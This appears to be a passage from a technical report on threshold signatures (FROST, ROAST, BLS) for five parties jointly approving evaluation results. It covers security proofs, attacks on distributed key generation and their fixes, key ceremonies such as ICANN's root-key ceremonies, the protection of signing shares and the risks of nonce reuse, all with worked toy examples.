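The coordinator normally checks the finished signature first. If it fails, the coordinator tests each partial signature separately, as in the toy case, to find who sent a bad one. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding that party from later sessions. This requires an authenticated channel, because otherwise someone could send a bad value in G1's name. The check can't distinguish a party that refuses to sign from one whose network is down, so the parties have to agree on a deadline for replies.

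Without a coordinator, a dishonest signer is harder to identify. *Threshold Cryptography II*, an account of FROST by the security firm CertiK, describes how such a signer can send different nonce commitments to different people. If D did this to E and G1, they would compute different challenges, and each could conclude that the other's honest partial signature was invalid. The signers can prevent this by signing their commitments and comparing the full lists before the second round. Two conflicting commitments signed by D would then be evidence against D.

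RFC 9591 points to ROAST, a protocol by Ruffing, Ronge and others, for groups that want a signature even when some members fail. ROAST runs FROST repeatedly without waiting for slow signers. Each signer becomes available for another session by sending a fresh pair of nonce commitments with its partial signature. As soon as three signers are available, the coordinator starts a new session with them.

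Suppose D and N both stop responding after sending their first commitments. The coordinator starts with D, E and G1, but only E and G1 reply. It then tries E, G1 and N, but N does not reply. The third session, with E, G1 and G2, succeeds. A party that has not answered one session never enters another, so two failing parties can spoil at most two sessions. In general, ROAST needs at most n − t + 1 sessions, as long as t parties are honest and eventually respond.

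All the sessions are for the same statement, so if D responds later and completes the first one, the result is two valid signatures on identical bytes, which does no harm. A group of five could also follow this procedure by hand, with someone phoning the parties who have not replied.

### Proofs for attackers who choose in advance

According to Nick and colleagues, the original security proof for FROST covered a variant with an extra round, rather than the two-round protocol that people use, and relied on a non-standard assumption about the hash function. Bellare, Crites and colleagues later proved the two-round version secure in *Better than Advertised Security for Non-Interactive Threshold Signatures*.

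Their proof covers an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to t − 1 parties, which is two of the five here. It treats the hash function as truly random and assumes that the one-more discrete logarithm problem is hard. In this problem, an attacker must find several discrete logarithms and can have discrete logarithms computed on request, but one fewer than it must find. This assumption is stronger than the one behind an ordinary Schnorr signature.

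Bellare and colleagues also tightened the definition of a forgery. The older definition did not count a full signature as a forgery if even one honest party had sent a partial signature on the same message. A scheme could therefore pass as secure even if D could complete a three-party approval with only one partial signature from E. They proved that with FROST, if only D is dishonest, a valid signature requires at least two honest parties to have answered the same request from the coordinator.

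This is static security, which assumes the attacker chooses its victims before the protocol starts. A real attacker might watch several signings before deciding whose official to bribe or whose computer to break into. Security against attackers who choose as they go is called adaptive security. Crites (2026), in *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, notes that the US standards agency NIST has expressed a strong preference for schemes that provably have it. She adds that the lack of a proof does not mean an attack exists.

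### Attackers who choose along the way

*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes how an adaptive attack on FROST might work. The attacker needs no partial signatures or parallel sessions. The attack uses the public key for each party's secret share, and everyone in the group can see these public keys.

The attacker raises the group key and these public keys to random powers and multiplies them to get R. It then hashes R with the group key and a false statement to get the challenge. To complete the signature, it needs one particular combination of the numbers that define the secret curve. The shares of t − 1 corrupted parties reveal only some combinations. If the attacker can find t − 1 parties whose shares reveal the one it needs, it can corrupt them and sign the false statement.

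In a large group there are so many possible sets that a suitable one may well exist, but nobody knows whether it can be found quickly. Crites and Stewart therefore call the attack plausible. They showed that FROST and many similar schemes can't be proved fully adaptively secure without changing them or assuming that this search is hard. This also applies to ROAST, because it runs on top of FROST.

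This attack is impractical with five parties. Under a three-of-five rule, the attacker can corrupt two parties, which gives only ten possible pairs. For each pair, exactly one challenge would let the attack succeed, so at most ten of about 2^252 possible challenges would work. The attacker should expect to compute more than 2^248 hashes before finding one.

In *On the Adaptive Security of FROST*, Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025) proved the existing protocol secure when the attacker adaptively corrupts up to (t − 1)/2 parties, which is one party in a three-of-five group. They write t + 1 for the number of signers needed, so the bounds here are converted to this report's notation. This proof relies on essentially the same assumptions as the static one. For up to t − 1 corrupted parties, or two of the five, their proof also uses the algebraic group model and assumes that a new problem, the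 low-dimensional vector representation problem (LDVR), is hard. LDVR closely resembles the search that Crites and Stewart described. They proved without any assumptions that LDVR is hard for some group sizes, but in January 2026 Crites still listed the general question as open.

Other researchers have changed the protocol to avoid LDVR. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) presents FaFROST+, which keeps the two rounds and can still identify a signer who sends a bad value. An earlier version by Baecker and colleagues avoided the problem by not publishing the values the plausible attack uses, which determine each party's share. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ms-FROST, another two-round variant, with a proof in the algebraic group model.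 *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) gives a three-round scheme that assumes only that ordinary discrete logarithms are hard.

| Proof | Scheme | When the attacker chooses | Corrupted parties allowed | In a three-of-five group | Needs LDVR to be hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and colleagues | FROST | In advance | t − 1 | 2 | No |
| Crites and colleagues, first result | FROST | Along the way | (t − 1)/2 | 1 | No |
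| Crites and colleagues, second result | FROST | Along the way | t − 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Baecker and colleagues | FaFROST+ | Along the way | t − 1 | 2 | No |
| Bacho and colleagues | ms-FROST | Along the way | t − 1 | 2 | No |

For five parties, the static proof already provides most of the security needed against adaptive attacks. Suppose someone had an adaptive attack on a three-of-five group. We could turn it into a static attack by guessing at the start which two parties the attacker will corrupt. We take over those two, run them honestly until the attacker chooses to corrupt them, and give up if the attacker chooses anyone else. There are ten pairs, so the guess is right at least one time in ten. An adaptive attacker's chance of success is therefore at most ten times the static proof's bound, a loss of a little over three bits of security.

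Bellare and colleagues mention this argument and give the loss as 2^n, or 32 for five parties, because they count sets of every size. They consider the loss acceptable for the small groups common in practice. A 64-of-128 group would have about 2^124 sets to guess from, which would make the argument worthless. The five parties can use FROST as RFC 9591 specifies it. They would gain about three bits in the proof by switching to one of the newer variants, but would give up a finished specification.

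## How are the keys generated, and what is a key ceremony for?

With separate signatures or BLS multi-signatures, each party generates its own key pair, and the only joint step is registering the public keys in the founding document. If G2's random number generator is faulty, G2 gets a bad key, but the other four parties' keys are unaffected.

In a threshold scheme, the five parties must end up with shares of one private key, but anyone who ever held the whole key could approve results alone. A signature made that way would look exactly like one made by three parties, so readers have to rely on evidence about how the key was generated. A key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure, produces that evidence. If the parties generate separate keys instead, a simpler ceremony may be enough, such as a video call in which five officials read out the hashes of their public keys.

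### The trusted dealer

The easiest way to make a group key is to have one party, the dealer, choose the private key, split it with Shamir's method, hand out the shares and delete everything else. This suits a company that wants to spread its own key over several machines.

Rivals have good reason to reject a dealer. Suppose N acts as dealer. N can't prove that it deleted the key, and an intruder who had access to N's computer while the key was there could also have a copy. CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography I* treats a dealer as a risk even if the key is later deleted. Even an honest dealer weakens the signature as evidence. If D wants to disown an embarrassing result in 2031, it can say that N forged the approval, and N couldn't refute this. The monitor in Simmons's test-ban system faced the same accusation.

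### Distributed key generation step by step

In distributed key generation (DKG), every party acts as the dealer of a random secret of its own. The group's private key is the sum of the five secrets, but nobody ever computes that sum. The usual protocol is Pedersen's, which runs a sharing scheme by Paul Feldman once for each party. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) sets out the mathematics. For a three-of-five rule, with D, E, G1, G2 and N numbered 1 to 5, it works like this:

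1. Each party picks a random curve f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x². The number a₀ is its contribution to the private key.
2. It publishes three commitments, A₀ = g^a₀, A₁ = g^a₁ and A₂ = g^a₂, and proves that it knows a₀.
3. It sends party i the value f(i) over an encrypted channel. The numbering starts at 1 because f(0) is the secret itself.
4. Party i tests the value s that it received by checking that g^s = A₀ · A₁^i · A₂^(i²). This is Feldman's test.
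5. If the test fails, party i complains publicly. The sender must then publish the value, and everyone repeats the test. If the published value passes, party i uses it. Otherwise, the group excludes the sender or starts again.
6. Each party adds up the values meant for it, including one from its own curve, to get its signing share. Everyone multiplies the five A₀ commitments together to get the group key.

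The test works because the right-hand side equals g^(a₀ + a₁i + a₂i²), which is g^f(i) for an honest sender. In general, each party needs t coefficients and t commitments for a t-of-n rule.

We can run this with the toy group from the first section, working modulo 23 with g = 2 and taking exponents modulo 11.

| Party | Secret curve | Value for E (x = 2), modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 + 5x + 2x² | 10 |
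| E | 7 + x + 4x² | 3 |
| G1 | 2 + 5x + x² | 5 |
| G2 | 9 + 3x + 5x² | 2 |
| N | 6 + x + 3x² | 9 |

D's commitments are 2^3, 2^5 and 2^2, which equal 8, 9 and 4 modulo 23. To check the value 10 that D sent, E computes 2^10 = 1,024 and 8 × 9^2 × 4^4 = 165,888, which both equal 12 modulo 23. If D had sent 9 instead, the first result would have been 6 and the check would have failed.

E's values add up to 29, so its signing share is 7 modulo 11. The other parties get 2, 9, 8 and 4 in the same way. The private key is 3 + 7 + 2 + 9 + 6 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11, but D knows only its own contribution, 3. The public group key is the product of the five A₀ commitments, which is 9 modulo 23, the same as 2^5. D, E and G1 can use the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 from the threshold BLS example, since 3 × 2 − 3 × 7 + 9 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11 and so matches the private key.

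Computing time is no obstacle to distributed key generation. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* reports that in one protocol with 64 parties, each party took 71 milliseconds to share its secret and 359 milliseconds to verify the full transcript. Even with 8,192 parties, sharing took 8 seconds and verification took 42 seconds.

### A participant who raises the threshold

Step 4 confirms that a value lies on the sender's curve, but not that the curve has the right number of coefficients. Suppose D secretly uses 3 + 5x + 2x² + 3x³ and publishes four commitments. If the other parties' software accepts a list of any length, all the tests pass. The combined curve then also has four coefficients, so it takes four shares to determine it. D, E and G1, with shares 5, 9 and 2, would compute 3 × 5 − 3 × 9 + 2, which leaves 1 instead of 5, so their signatures would fail.

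With six coefficients, D could make the key unusable, because five parties can't supply six shares. As Trail of Bits point out, some software would then blame honest participants for the failure. Such an attack during a later redistribution of shares could lock up a key that already controls a large sum of money.

Trail of Bits found the problem while reviewing software for a client, Chainflip, whose code was safe because it checked the length of the list. Ten other codebases lacked this check, including the reference implementation of FROST that Komlo maintains and the Zcash Foundation's version. Trail of Bits notified the maintainers in January 2024, and four soon reported that they had fixed the problem or planned to. Another project, WSTS, did not merge its fix until 1 October, according to *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*.

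The fix is to reject any party whose list does not contain exactly t commitments. This check also prevents a more dangerous attack, which Baird describes in *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* as giving the attacker full control of the private key. As in the rogue-key attack on BLS, N waits for the others' commitments, then chooses its own A₀ so that it knows the private key behind the product of all five parties' A₀ values. N doesn't know its own a₀, so with three coefficients it could not produce values that pass the other four parties' tests. With five coefficients, it can choose those four values freely and calculate commitments to fit them, so every test passes and N alone knows the group's private key.

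Each party's proof that it knows its a₀ is a second defence here, but some schemes need more. Ağırtaş and Yayla (2022), in *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup*, proposed a BLS scheme whose setup also uses Feldman's method. They report in a November 2026 revision that the original setup was insecure against an attacker who chooses the keys of all members but one. The parties must now prove that they know every coefficient of their curves.

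### A participant who biases the key

In 1999 Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin showed that dishonest participants in Pedersen's protocol can influence the group key. Suppose D and E want a key whose last bit is 0. E deliberately sends D a bad value. D waits for the other parties' commitments, then works out the group key with and without E's contribution. If the key with E's contribution ends in 0, D says nothing. Otherwise D complains, E fails to answer, and the group drops E. The key with E's contribution ends in 0 half the time, and when it doesn't, the key without it ends in 0 half the time, so D and E succeed with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

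Their remedy is to settle the membership before anyone can see the key. Each party first publishes commitments of the form g^a · h^b, where b is a random mask and nobody knows the exponent that links g and h. These let the recipients check their shares without revealing g^a. The parties publish the plain commitments, g^a, only after the complaints are over. If one party refuses then, the others reconstruct its contribution from their shares, so backing out no longer changes the key.

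The extra stage is probably unnecessary for the five parties. A key that ends in 0 is no easier to break, and *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* proves that several existing protocols are good enough for threshold BLS despite this kind of bias. Cryptographers have also proved that a close variant of FROST is secure when the keys are generated with Pedersen's simpler protocol plus proofs of possession. The five would not want to continue without E anyway. They can agree to start over after any failed test and to record who caused the restart.

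### Parties who finish with different views

Suppose D sends one set of commitments to E and another to G1, or the connection drops just as N is finishing. Some parties may believe they have a working group key while others have a different one or have given up and deleted their shares. If E publishes its version of the key, the group may be unable to sign under it. For a Bitcoin wallet, the result could be worse because someone might already have paid money into the wallet.

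Ruffing and Nick's *ChillDKG* proposes a protocol of the same name, for use with FROST, that deals with this by adding an agreement step. At the end of the session, each participant signs the full transcript with its own long-term key, and treats the group key as valid only once it holds matching signatures from all n participants. These signatures form a certificate. If N's connection fails at the last moment, anyone who has the certificate can send it to N, and N can then safely accept the same key. All five must take part in this step, even though any three can sign afterwards.

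The protocol is not finished. In *BIP Draft*, Ruffing (2024) announced version 0.2.0 that December, which fixed a security vulnerability. In April 2025 the text was still a draft and had no number in Bitcoin's series of improvement proposals. Blockstream's *The Key to FROST*, which introduced the proposal, says that Bitcoin developers had so far used FROST only in experimental software.

NIST may eventually provide a reference. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites submissions on key generation as well as signing. Of NIST's 60 preview entries, only TORTL is filed solely under key generation, and the FROST team's entry is filed only under signing. The full packages, with specifications and code, are still to come. Until then, the five parties would have to pick a protocol themselves and pay for a review of the software, which is a disadvantage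 of choosing FROST over a list of signatures.

### ICANN's ceremonies for the root key

The best-documented key ceremonies protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Computers that check signed DNS records trace them back to one key, the root key-signing key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate PTI as part of the IANA functions.

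Seven outsiders called crypto officers serve each of two sites, in Virginia and California. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of the seven must bring their credentials before the key can be used. No officer may have ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone. The current fourteen come from thirteen countries (IANA, *Trusted Community Representatives*). Seven more people, including one from China and two from the United States, hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them are needed to rebuild it.

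The whole private key sits inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing its keys. The officers' cards only switch the device on, so this is not a threshold signature. A 2008 proposal in the United States, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the key itself among several organisations. Under ICANN's arrangement, everyone relies on one operator's buildings and on the makers of its hardware, so the procedures around the device have to be strict.

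IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the safeguards for a key ceremony. The device is in one safe and the cards are in another, and no one may know the combinations to both. Each officer's card is in a deposit box that opens only with the officer's key and a guard key held by the ceremony administrator. Two authorised people must be in the room at all times, and witnesses from outside ICANN attest that everyone followed the script. Every card has the same publicly documented PIN, 11223344, because the protection comes from controlling the cards.

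To make a new key, staff activate one device, generate the key on it and read the key's hash aloud to the witnesses. They export the public key, make encrypted backups for both sites and restore the key onto the other devices. Couriers carry the second site's backups in sealed bags. If the chain of custody breaks in transit, ICANN must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

The present key dates from a ceremony in Virginia on 26 April 2024, which was scheduled to last six and a half hours. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* includes the script as proposed and as annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, the computer's logs, and a copy of its operating system with a hash. Someone who wasn't there can use these to check whether the staff departed from the script. Departures seem to be common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC about the April 2025 ceremony called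 it the first in two years of service without an exception to the script.

### The root key change of October 2026

Replacing the key took much longer than making it. A replacement planned for 2021 did not go ahead because officers could not travel during the pandemic, according to a timeline published by NOG.fi. ICANN generated a new key in April 2023 but learned that same month that the maker of its security modules would stop producing them without a successor model (ICANN (2024)). It abandoned the 2023 key and made another on new hardware a year later.

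That key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025 so that computers around the world could learn to trust it before it began signing on 11 October 2026. Before the switch, ICANN found that more than 95 per cent of the DNS servers that report such data had adopted it. Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan, although it was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal for 22 March. The next key is due on 30 April 2027, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

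The five parties will have far fewer readers, but some will build the group key into software or print it in a report. The founding document should therefore explain how the parties will announce a replacement key and how long the old and new keys will both be listed.

### The drand network

drand is a network that publishes random numbers for lotteries, audits and similar uses. Its operators, the League of Entropy, are more than twenty independent organisations in countries including the United States, China, Switzerland, Chile and the United Kingdom. League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* requires members to have experience of running critical infrastructure.

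Each random number comes from a threshold BLS signature on the number of the current round. Because every quorum produces the same signature, no member can change the result by choosing who signs with it. A dealer who generated the key could compute all future numbers, so the members generate it jointly.

Cloudflare notes that drand can add or remove member organisations by resharing while the public key stays the same. In the toy example, D, E and G1 hold the shares 2, 7 and 9, and their multipliers are 3, −3 and 1. The weighted shares are 6, −21 and 9, or 6, 1 and 9 modulo 11, and they add up to the private key, 5. Each of the three runs steps 1 to 5 again, using its weighted share as a₀ in place of a random number. Each new member checks that every A₀ matches the public key of the old share, then adds up the values it receives to get a share on a new curve that still starts at 5. Using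 more or fewer coefficients changes the threshold at the same time.

Resharing does not cancel the old shares. Three former holders who kept theirs could still sign under the same key, so the members have to delete the old shares once the new ones work.

drand's record also shows why groups should rehearse. Its test network stopped producing numbers before the ceremony for version 2 of the software, according to drand. The project also had to replace a whole network, fastnet, with a new one called quicknet after it found that fastnet did not follow the BLS specification.

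Keeping the same key when the membership changes suits drand, whose users only want the next number to be unpredictable. But someone reading an evaluation result wants to know which institutions approved it, and a reshared key would still verify new signatures after a company had replaced N. The five parties would do better to generate a new group key whenever the membership changes and keep the old one on record for earlier results.

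### A ceremony for the five parties

Each party should use its own computer, bought through its own channels, and compile the agreed software itself from published source code. If N supplied the five laptops, it would in effect be a trusted dealer. Officials don't need to travel, which avoids the kind of delays ICANN had during the pandemic. Each party can work from its own premises with an observer from another party in the room. For example, someone from G2 could observe at G1's office, and someone from E at D's.

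Each party should also supply its own randomness. The private key is the sum of the parties' contributions, so an outsider can't predict it as long as at least one contribution can't be guessed. If some parties would rather not contribute, the group could use a protocol by Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026), which separates those who supply randomness from those who receive shares. With a three-of-five rule there must still be at least three suppliers, because if there were only two, they could pool their secrets and learn the whole key.

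Before they publish the key, the parties should have all ten possible quorums of three sign a rehearsal statement. This takes a few minutes and would expose a raised threshold or a defective share. The published transcript would then contain the following:

| Item | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Five lists of commitments | Each list has three entries, and the first entries multiply to the group key |
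| Five proofs of possession | Each party knew its own contribution |
| Complaints and replies | Every disputed value passed Feldman's test or led to a restart |
| Five signatures on the transcript's hash | All five parties accepted the same outcome |
| Ten rehearsal signatures | Every quorum of three can sign |

Anyone can repeat these checks years later without relying on video. For values that nobody disputed, outsiders must take the recipients' word that the test passed, because those values stay secret. Observers also can't tell whether a party copied its share onto a second machine, or whether three parties pooled their shares afterwards, though those three could approve any statement together anyway.

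### Tying the group key to named institutions

A group key is 32 bytes long and contains no names. Someone who tampered with the founding document on its way to a reader could replace the key with their own and sign false results, as the operator could with Sandia's early inspection device.

The parties can make this difficult by publishing the key in several places that no single intruder controls. Each party would sign the founding document with an ordinary key that the public already knows to be that party's, and post the group key's hash on its own website. G1 and G2 could also print the hash in their governments' official journals. A reader who finds the same hash on G1's and G2's sites knows that a forger would have had to break into both.

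ICANN's arrangements for the root key are a useful model. IANA provides a file of trusted keys, a separate signature for the file, the certificates needed to check that signature, and a tool for checking it. Many software makers also ship the keys with their products. The IANA policy forbids using a key until its backups are safely stored at every site. The five could likewise wait to use the group key until all of them have signed the transcript and confirmed that their shares are safe.

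### Could the key be generated inside an enclave?

A single enclave could act as the dealer. It would generate the private key, encrypt one share to each party and shut down. Its attestation would show that the program kept no copy. This is simpler than distributed generation and much safer than generating the key on N's laptop.

But the parties' keys would then depend on the chip maker and the cloud provider. A flaw in the enclave that handles the keys could leak a key used to approve every future result, and nobody would notice from the signatures. This is more serious than a flaw in the evaluation enclave, which might spoil one run.

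It makes more sense for each party to run its part of the distributed protocol in its own enclave, preferably on chips from different manufacturers. The enclaves' attestations can go into the transcript as evidence that all five parties ran the agreed code, including the check on the number of commitments. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one manufacturer's chips gets the shares of every party using them, so no manufacturer should supply chips for more than two of the five parties.

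## How should each party hold and protect its signing share?

After the key ceremony, each party has to keep a secret of about 32 bytes safe for years. Someone could copy a secret that short onto a card by hand without leaving a trace. Most precautions are the same for a FROST share and for a private key that a party generated itself.

Suppose G1 keeps its share on an office server. An intruder could steal it, or the disk could fail without a backup. An administrator could take a copy home. A minister could order the official in charge to sign a result that the institute knows is wrong. And if the server signs every request that arrives in the right format, an intruder can obtain a signature without stealing the share or fooling anyone. Precautions against one danger can make another worse. For example, backups make the share harder to lose but give a thief more copies to steal.

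### What a thief can do

| Shares stolen, three-of-five rule | Separate signatures or BLS multi-signatures | FROST or threshold BLS |
|---|---|---|
| One | The thief can sign anything in the victim's name | The thief can make partial signatures, but nothing that outsiders would accept |
| Two (t − 1) | The thief can sign in two names and needs one more party | The thief still can't compute the private key and needs one more partial signature |
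| Three (t) | The thief has a quorum, and the signature names the three victims | The thief has the whole private key, and the signature names nobody |

A single stolen key does more immediate harm when the parties sign separately. The thief could publish a retraction of run 4 in G1's name, and the signature would pass every check. But G1 would see the forgery and could announce the theft. With FROST, nobody can tell from a finished signature whether G1's share was used to make it.

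A thief who steals three separate keys learns nothing about the other two, and the keys of D, E and G1 would not satisfy the rule "any three, including G2 or N". But three FROST shares determine the whole secret curve, so a thief who steals them can also compute the remaining two shares.

### Where to keep a share

| Place | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Administrators and intruders can't copy the share | Whoever controls the connected server can request signatures |
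| Enclave | The computer's operator can't read the share | A flaw in the chip could leak it, and the operator can restore old data |
| Offline machine | Intruders can't reach it over a network | Anyone who gets into the room can tamper with it |
| Split among several officers | One dishonest or absent officer can't misuse or block it | The institution can order all of them to sign |

A module that signs automatically prevents the signing share from being copied but not from being misused. G1 can reduce the risk of misuse by requiring an official to insert a card for each signature and compare the statement's hash on a separate device. The hash comparison also guards against tampered signing screens.

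The five parties approve only a few results a month, so an offline laptop in a safe is a realistic choice. For a separate signature or a BLS signature, an official takes the statement to the laptop on a memory stick and brings back the signature. FROST has two rounds, so it takes two trips, and the laptop should stay on between them to keep its nonces in memory. If the laptop loses power, the parties can start again with new nonces.

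Splitting the share helps an official who is pressured to sign, because she can truthfully say that she can't sign alone. It doesn't help if the government orders the whole institute to sign. The other parties then have to provide the protection, which is a good reason for G1 and G2 to belong to different countries.

### Which modules support BLS or FROST?

Parties that sign separately with Ed25519 can buy a suitable ready-made module. Securosys' *List of Algorithms and Functions* (2025) includes Ed25519 among the functions that its modules enable by default. BLS12-381 is optional and may need a separate licence. The modules disable it in FIPS mode, which restricts them to algorithms that US federal standards allow. The configuration evaluated under the international Common Criteria scheme also excludes it. The list cites versions 02 and 04 of the BLS draft, so parties using BLS would need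 to test compatibility with the current version, 07.

IBM documents a module function that makes ordinary Schnorr signatures once an administrator has enabled it. Neither company lists FROST, and IBM's list of its own mechanisms does not include BLS. Smaller devices may support BLS too, since code from the wallet maker Ledger, mirrored on Rust Digger, contains system calls for making and merging BLS signatures.

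A module that supports BLS can in principle also produce partial signatures for threshold BLS, because these are ordinary BLS signatures made with the share as the private key. But unless the module can run the distributed key generation itself, the party has to generate the share elsewhere and import it.

An ordinary Schnorr module can't act as a FROST signer in this way because it picks its own nonce and computes the challenge from that nonce alone. A FROST signer must use a challenge that depends on every signer's nonces.

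The usual workaround is to encrypt the share with a key that never leaves the module. To sign, the party's server has the module decrypt the share, computes the partial signature in its own memory and then erases the share. This protects the share if a disk or backup is stolen, but malware on the server can copy it during the few milliseconds it is in memory. Computing the partial signature in an enclave makes copying harder. Some manufacturers let customers load their own code into the module, which keeps the share inside, but the party then has to pay for a review of that code.

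Smart cards are not yet a good alternative. *Enabling Efficient Threshold Signature Computation via Java Card API* (Dufka and Švenda, 2023) examines how to run threshold signature protocols on them, and *JCFROST* implements one such protocol, FROST. The *JCFROST* documentation describes the program as a demonstration and warns that an attacker who precisely measures how long its calculations take can learn secrets. It recommends using the card only as an additional safeguard.

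Government institutes may also be restricted in which algorithms they can use. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes new guidance from the US National Security Agency that lists Ed25519's family of signatures and pairing-based cryptography as not approved, though he notes that this does not mean they are insecure.

### Splitting one party's share among its officers

G1 could keep its share in one module and give three officers activation cards, any two of which would activate the module. ICANN protects the DNS root key in a similar way. G1 should check that its other software supports requiring two cards, because Entrust's *HSM requirements* for its certificate and timestamping products rule out card sets that need more than one.

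G1 could also split the share itself between two officers. In the threshold BLS example, G1's share was 21, so one officer could hold 8 and the other 13. They would sign separately, and their results, H(m)^8 and H(m)^13, multiply to H(m)^21, which is G1's normal partial signature. Nobody would need to put the share back together, and the other four parties would not need to know about the split. To allow for absences, G1 could use Shamir's method to let any two of three officers sign.

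The CHESS research project describes splitting a key between one person's phone and smart card. Tapping the card on the phone runs the signing protocol, so a thief would need both. Each officer could split a FROST share the same way, but the two devices would have to generate nonces jointly. RFC 9591 does not cover this, so a specialist should review the design.

### Why reusing nonces reveals the share

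A FROST partial signature is d + b·e + λsc, where d and e are the signer's nonces, b is the binding factor, λ is the Lagrange weight, s is the signing share and c is the challenge. The coordinator can compute b, λ and c from the commitments, the group key and the statement, but does not know d, e or s, so one partial signature gives it one equation with three unknowns. If the signer reuses d and e in three partial signatures, the coordinator has three equations, which are generally enough to find s.

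In the earlier toy example, signer 1 had the share 59, the nonces 5 and 8 and the weight 52, modulo 101. Suppose it uses those nonces for two more statements, with the challenges 2 and 4:

| Statement | b | λc, modulo 101 | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 15 | 37 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 27 |

Subtracting statement 1's equation from statement 2's removes d and leaves 7 = e − 12s. Subtracting statement 2's equation from statement 3's leaves −17 = e + 3s. Subtracting the first result from the second gives 15s = −24 ≡ 77 (mod 101), so s = 59. RFC 9591 lets signers use an open channel, so an eavesdropper could do the same calculation.

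A signer is much more likely to repeat a nonce because its computer was restored from a backup than by chance. Connolly and colleagues put the probability of a chance repeat at no more than 2^−128 for a signer that makes up to 2^64 signatures with a sound random number generator.

Suppose N signs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its operators can save and restore in full. On Monday N generates twenty pairs of nonces and sends the commitments to the coordinator, and that night the backup system saves the machine. On Tuesday N signs with the first pair and deletes it. On Wednesday the machine crashes and staff restore Monday's copy, in which the first pair still looks unused. If N signs with that pair again, and another restore leads N to use it a third time, the coordinator has three equations, enough to solve for N's share. Restored copies can also start with the random number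 generator in the same state and generate identical new nonces. Hashing the share into each nonce, as RFC 9591 requires, doesn't prevent this because the copies hold the same share.

N should therefore back up the share but never the nonces, and should discard all unused nonces whenever the machine restarts. It should not restore a saved image of the signing machine's memory. Keeping a list of used nonces on the same machine does not prevent reuse, because restoring the machine also restores the old list. An enclave has the same problem if it stores nonces on a disk its host controls. Connolly and colleagues suggest the coordinator could track commitments to catch repeats, but a dishonest coordinator would have no reason to report them.

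A party can safely restore a BLS key or an ordinary Ed25519 key from a backup, because neither scheme needs fresh random nonces.

### The cryptologists who lost an election result

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, had to abandon an election because one trustee had irretrievably lost his part of the decryption key. According to the announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), three trustees each held a part, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome.

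*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) identifies Moti Yung as the trustee who lost the key and reports that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the repeat election. heise online's *WTF* adds that all trustees would have to follow a set procedure for handling their keys. NDTV reports that Yung resigned, that Michel Abdalla replaced him, and that the new vote ran from 21 November to 20 December.

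The trustees held shares of a decryption key, not a signing key. The votes were already encrypted, so a new key could not open them and the members had to vote again. If the five parties lost three FROST shares, they could no longer sign under that group key, but everyone could still read the result statement. Earlier signatures would remain valid, and the parties could generate a new key and sign the statement again.

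Requiring every trustee to sign is fragile in both cases, as the availability figures for the all-of-five rule showed. A two-of-three rule is more robust but gives up the original protection, because any two trustees can collude. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, proposed a three-of-five rule instead, which stops two colluding trustees and tolerates two lost keys.

### Refreshing the shares

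Under a three-of-five rule, a thief who breaks into D this year, E next year and G1 the year after ends up with a quorum. Proactive refresh prevents this by replacing all the shares at regular intervals without changing the group key, so the thief needs three shares from the same interval, or epoch. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, credit the idea to Ostrovsky and Yung. They think refresh could have made some large cryptocurrency thefts harder, including the 2022 theft from the Ronin network.

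To refresh, the parties add a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, which changes their shares but not the private key. In the key generation example, the private key was 5 modulo 11. Suppose the random curve is x + x²:

| | D | E | G1 | G2 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| x + x², modulo 11 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| New share | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

D, E and G1 can still use the multipliers 3, −3 and 1. Their new shares give 3 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 10 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11, as before. A thief who combined the old shares of D and E with the new share of G1 would get 3 × 2 − 3 × 7 + 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11 instead of 5.

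Each party should pick its own random curve and send every party a value from it, as in the original key generation. Each party then adds up the values it receives. If one party chose the curve alone, it could use it to convert stolen old shares into new ones. Feldman's test works here too, but the first commitment must also be g^0, which is 1. Otherwise, the refresh could change the private key.

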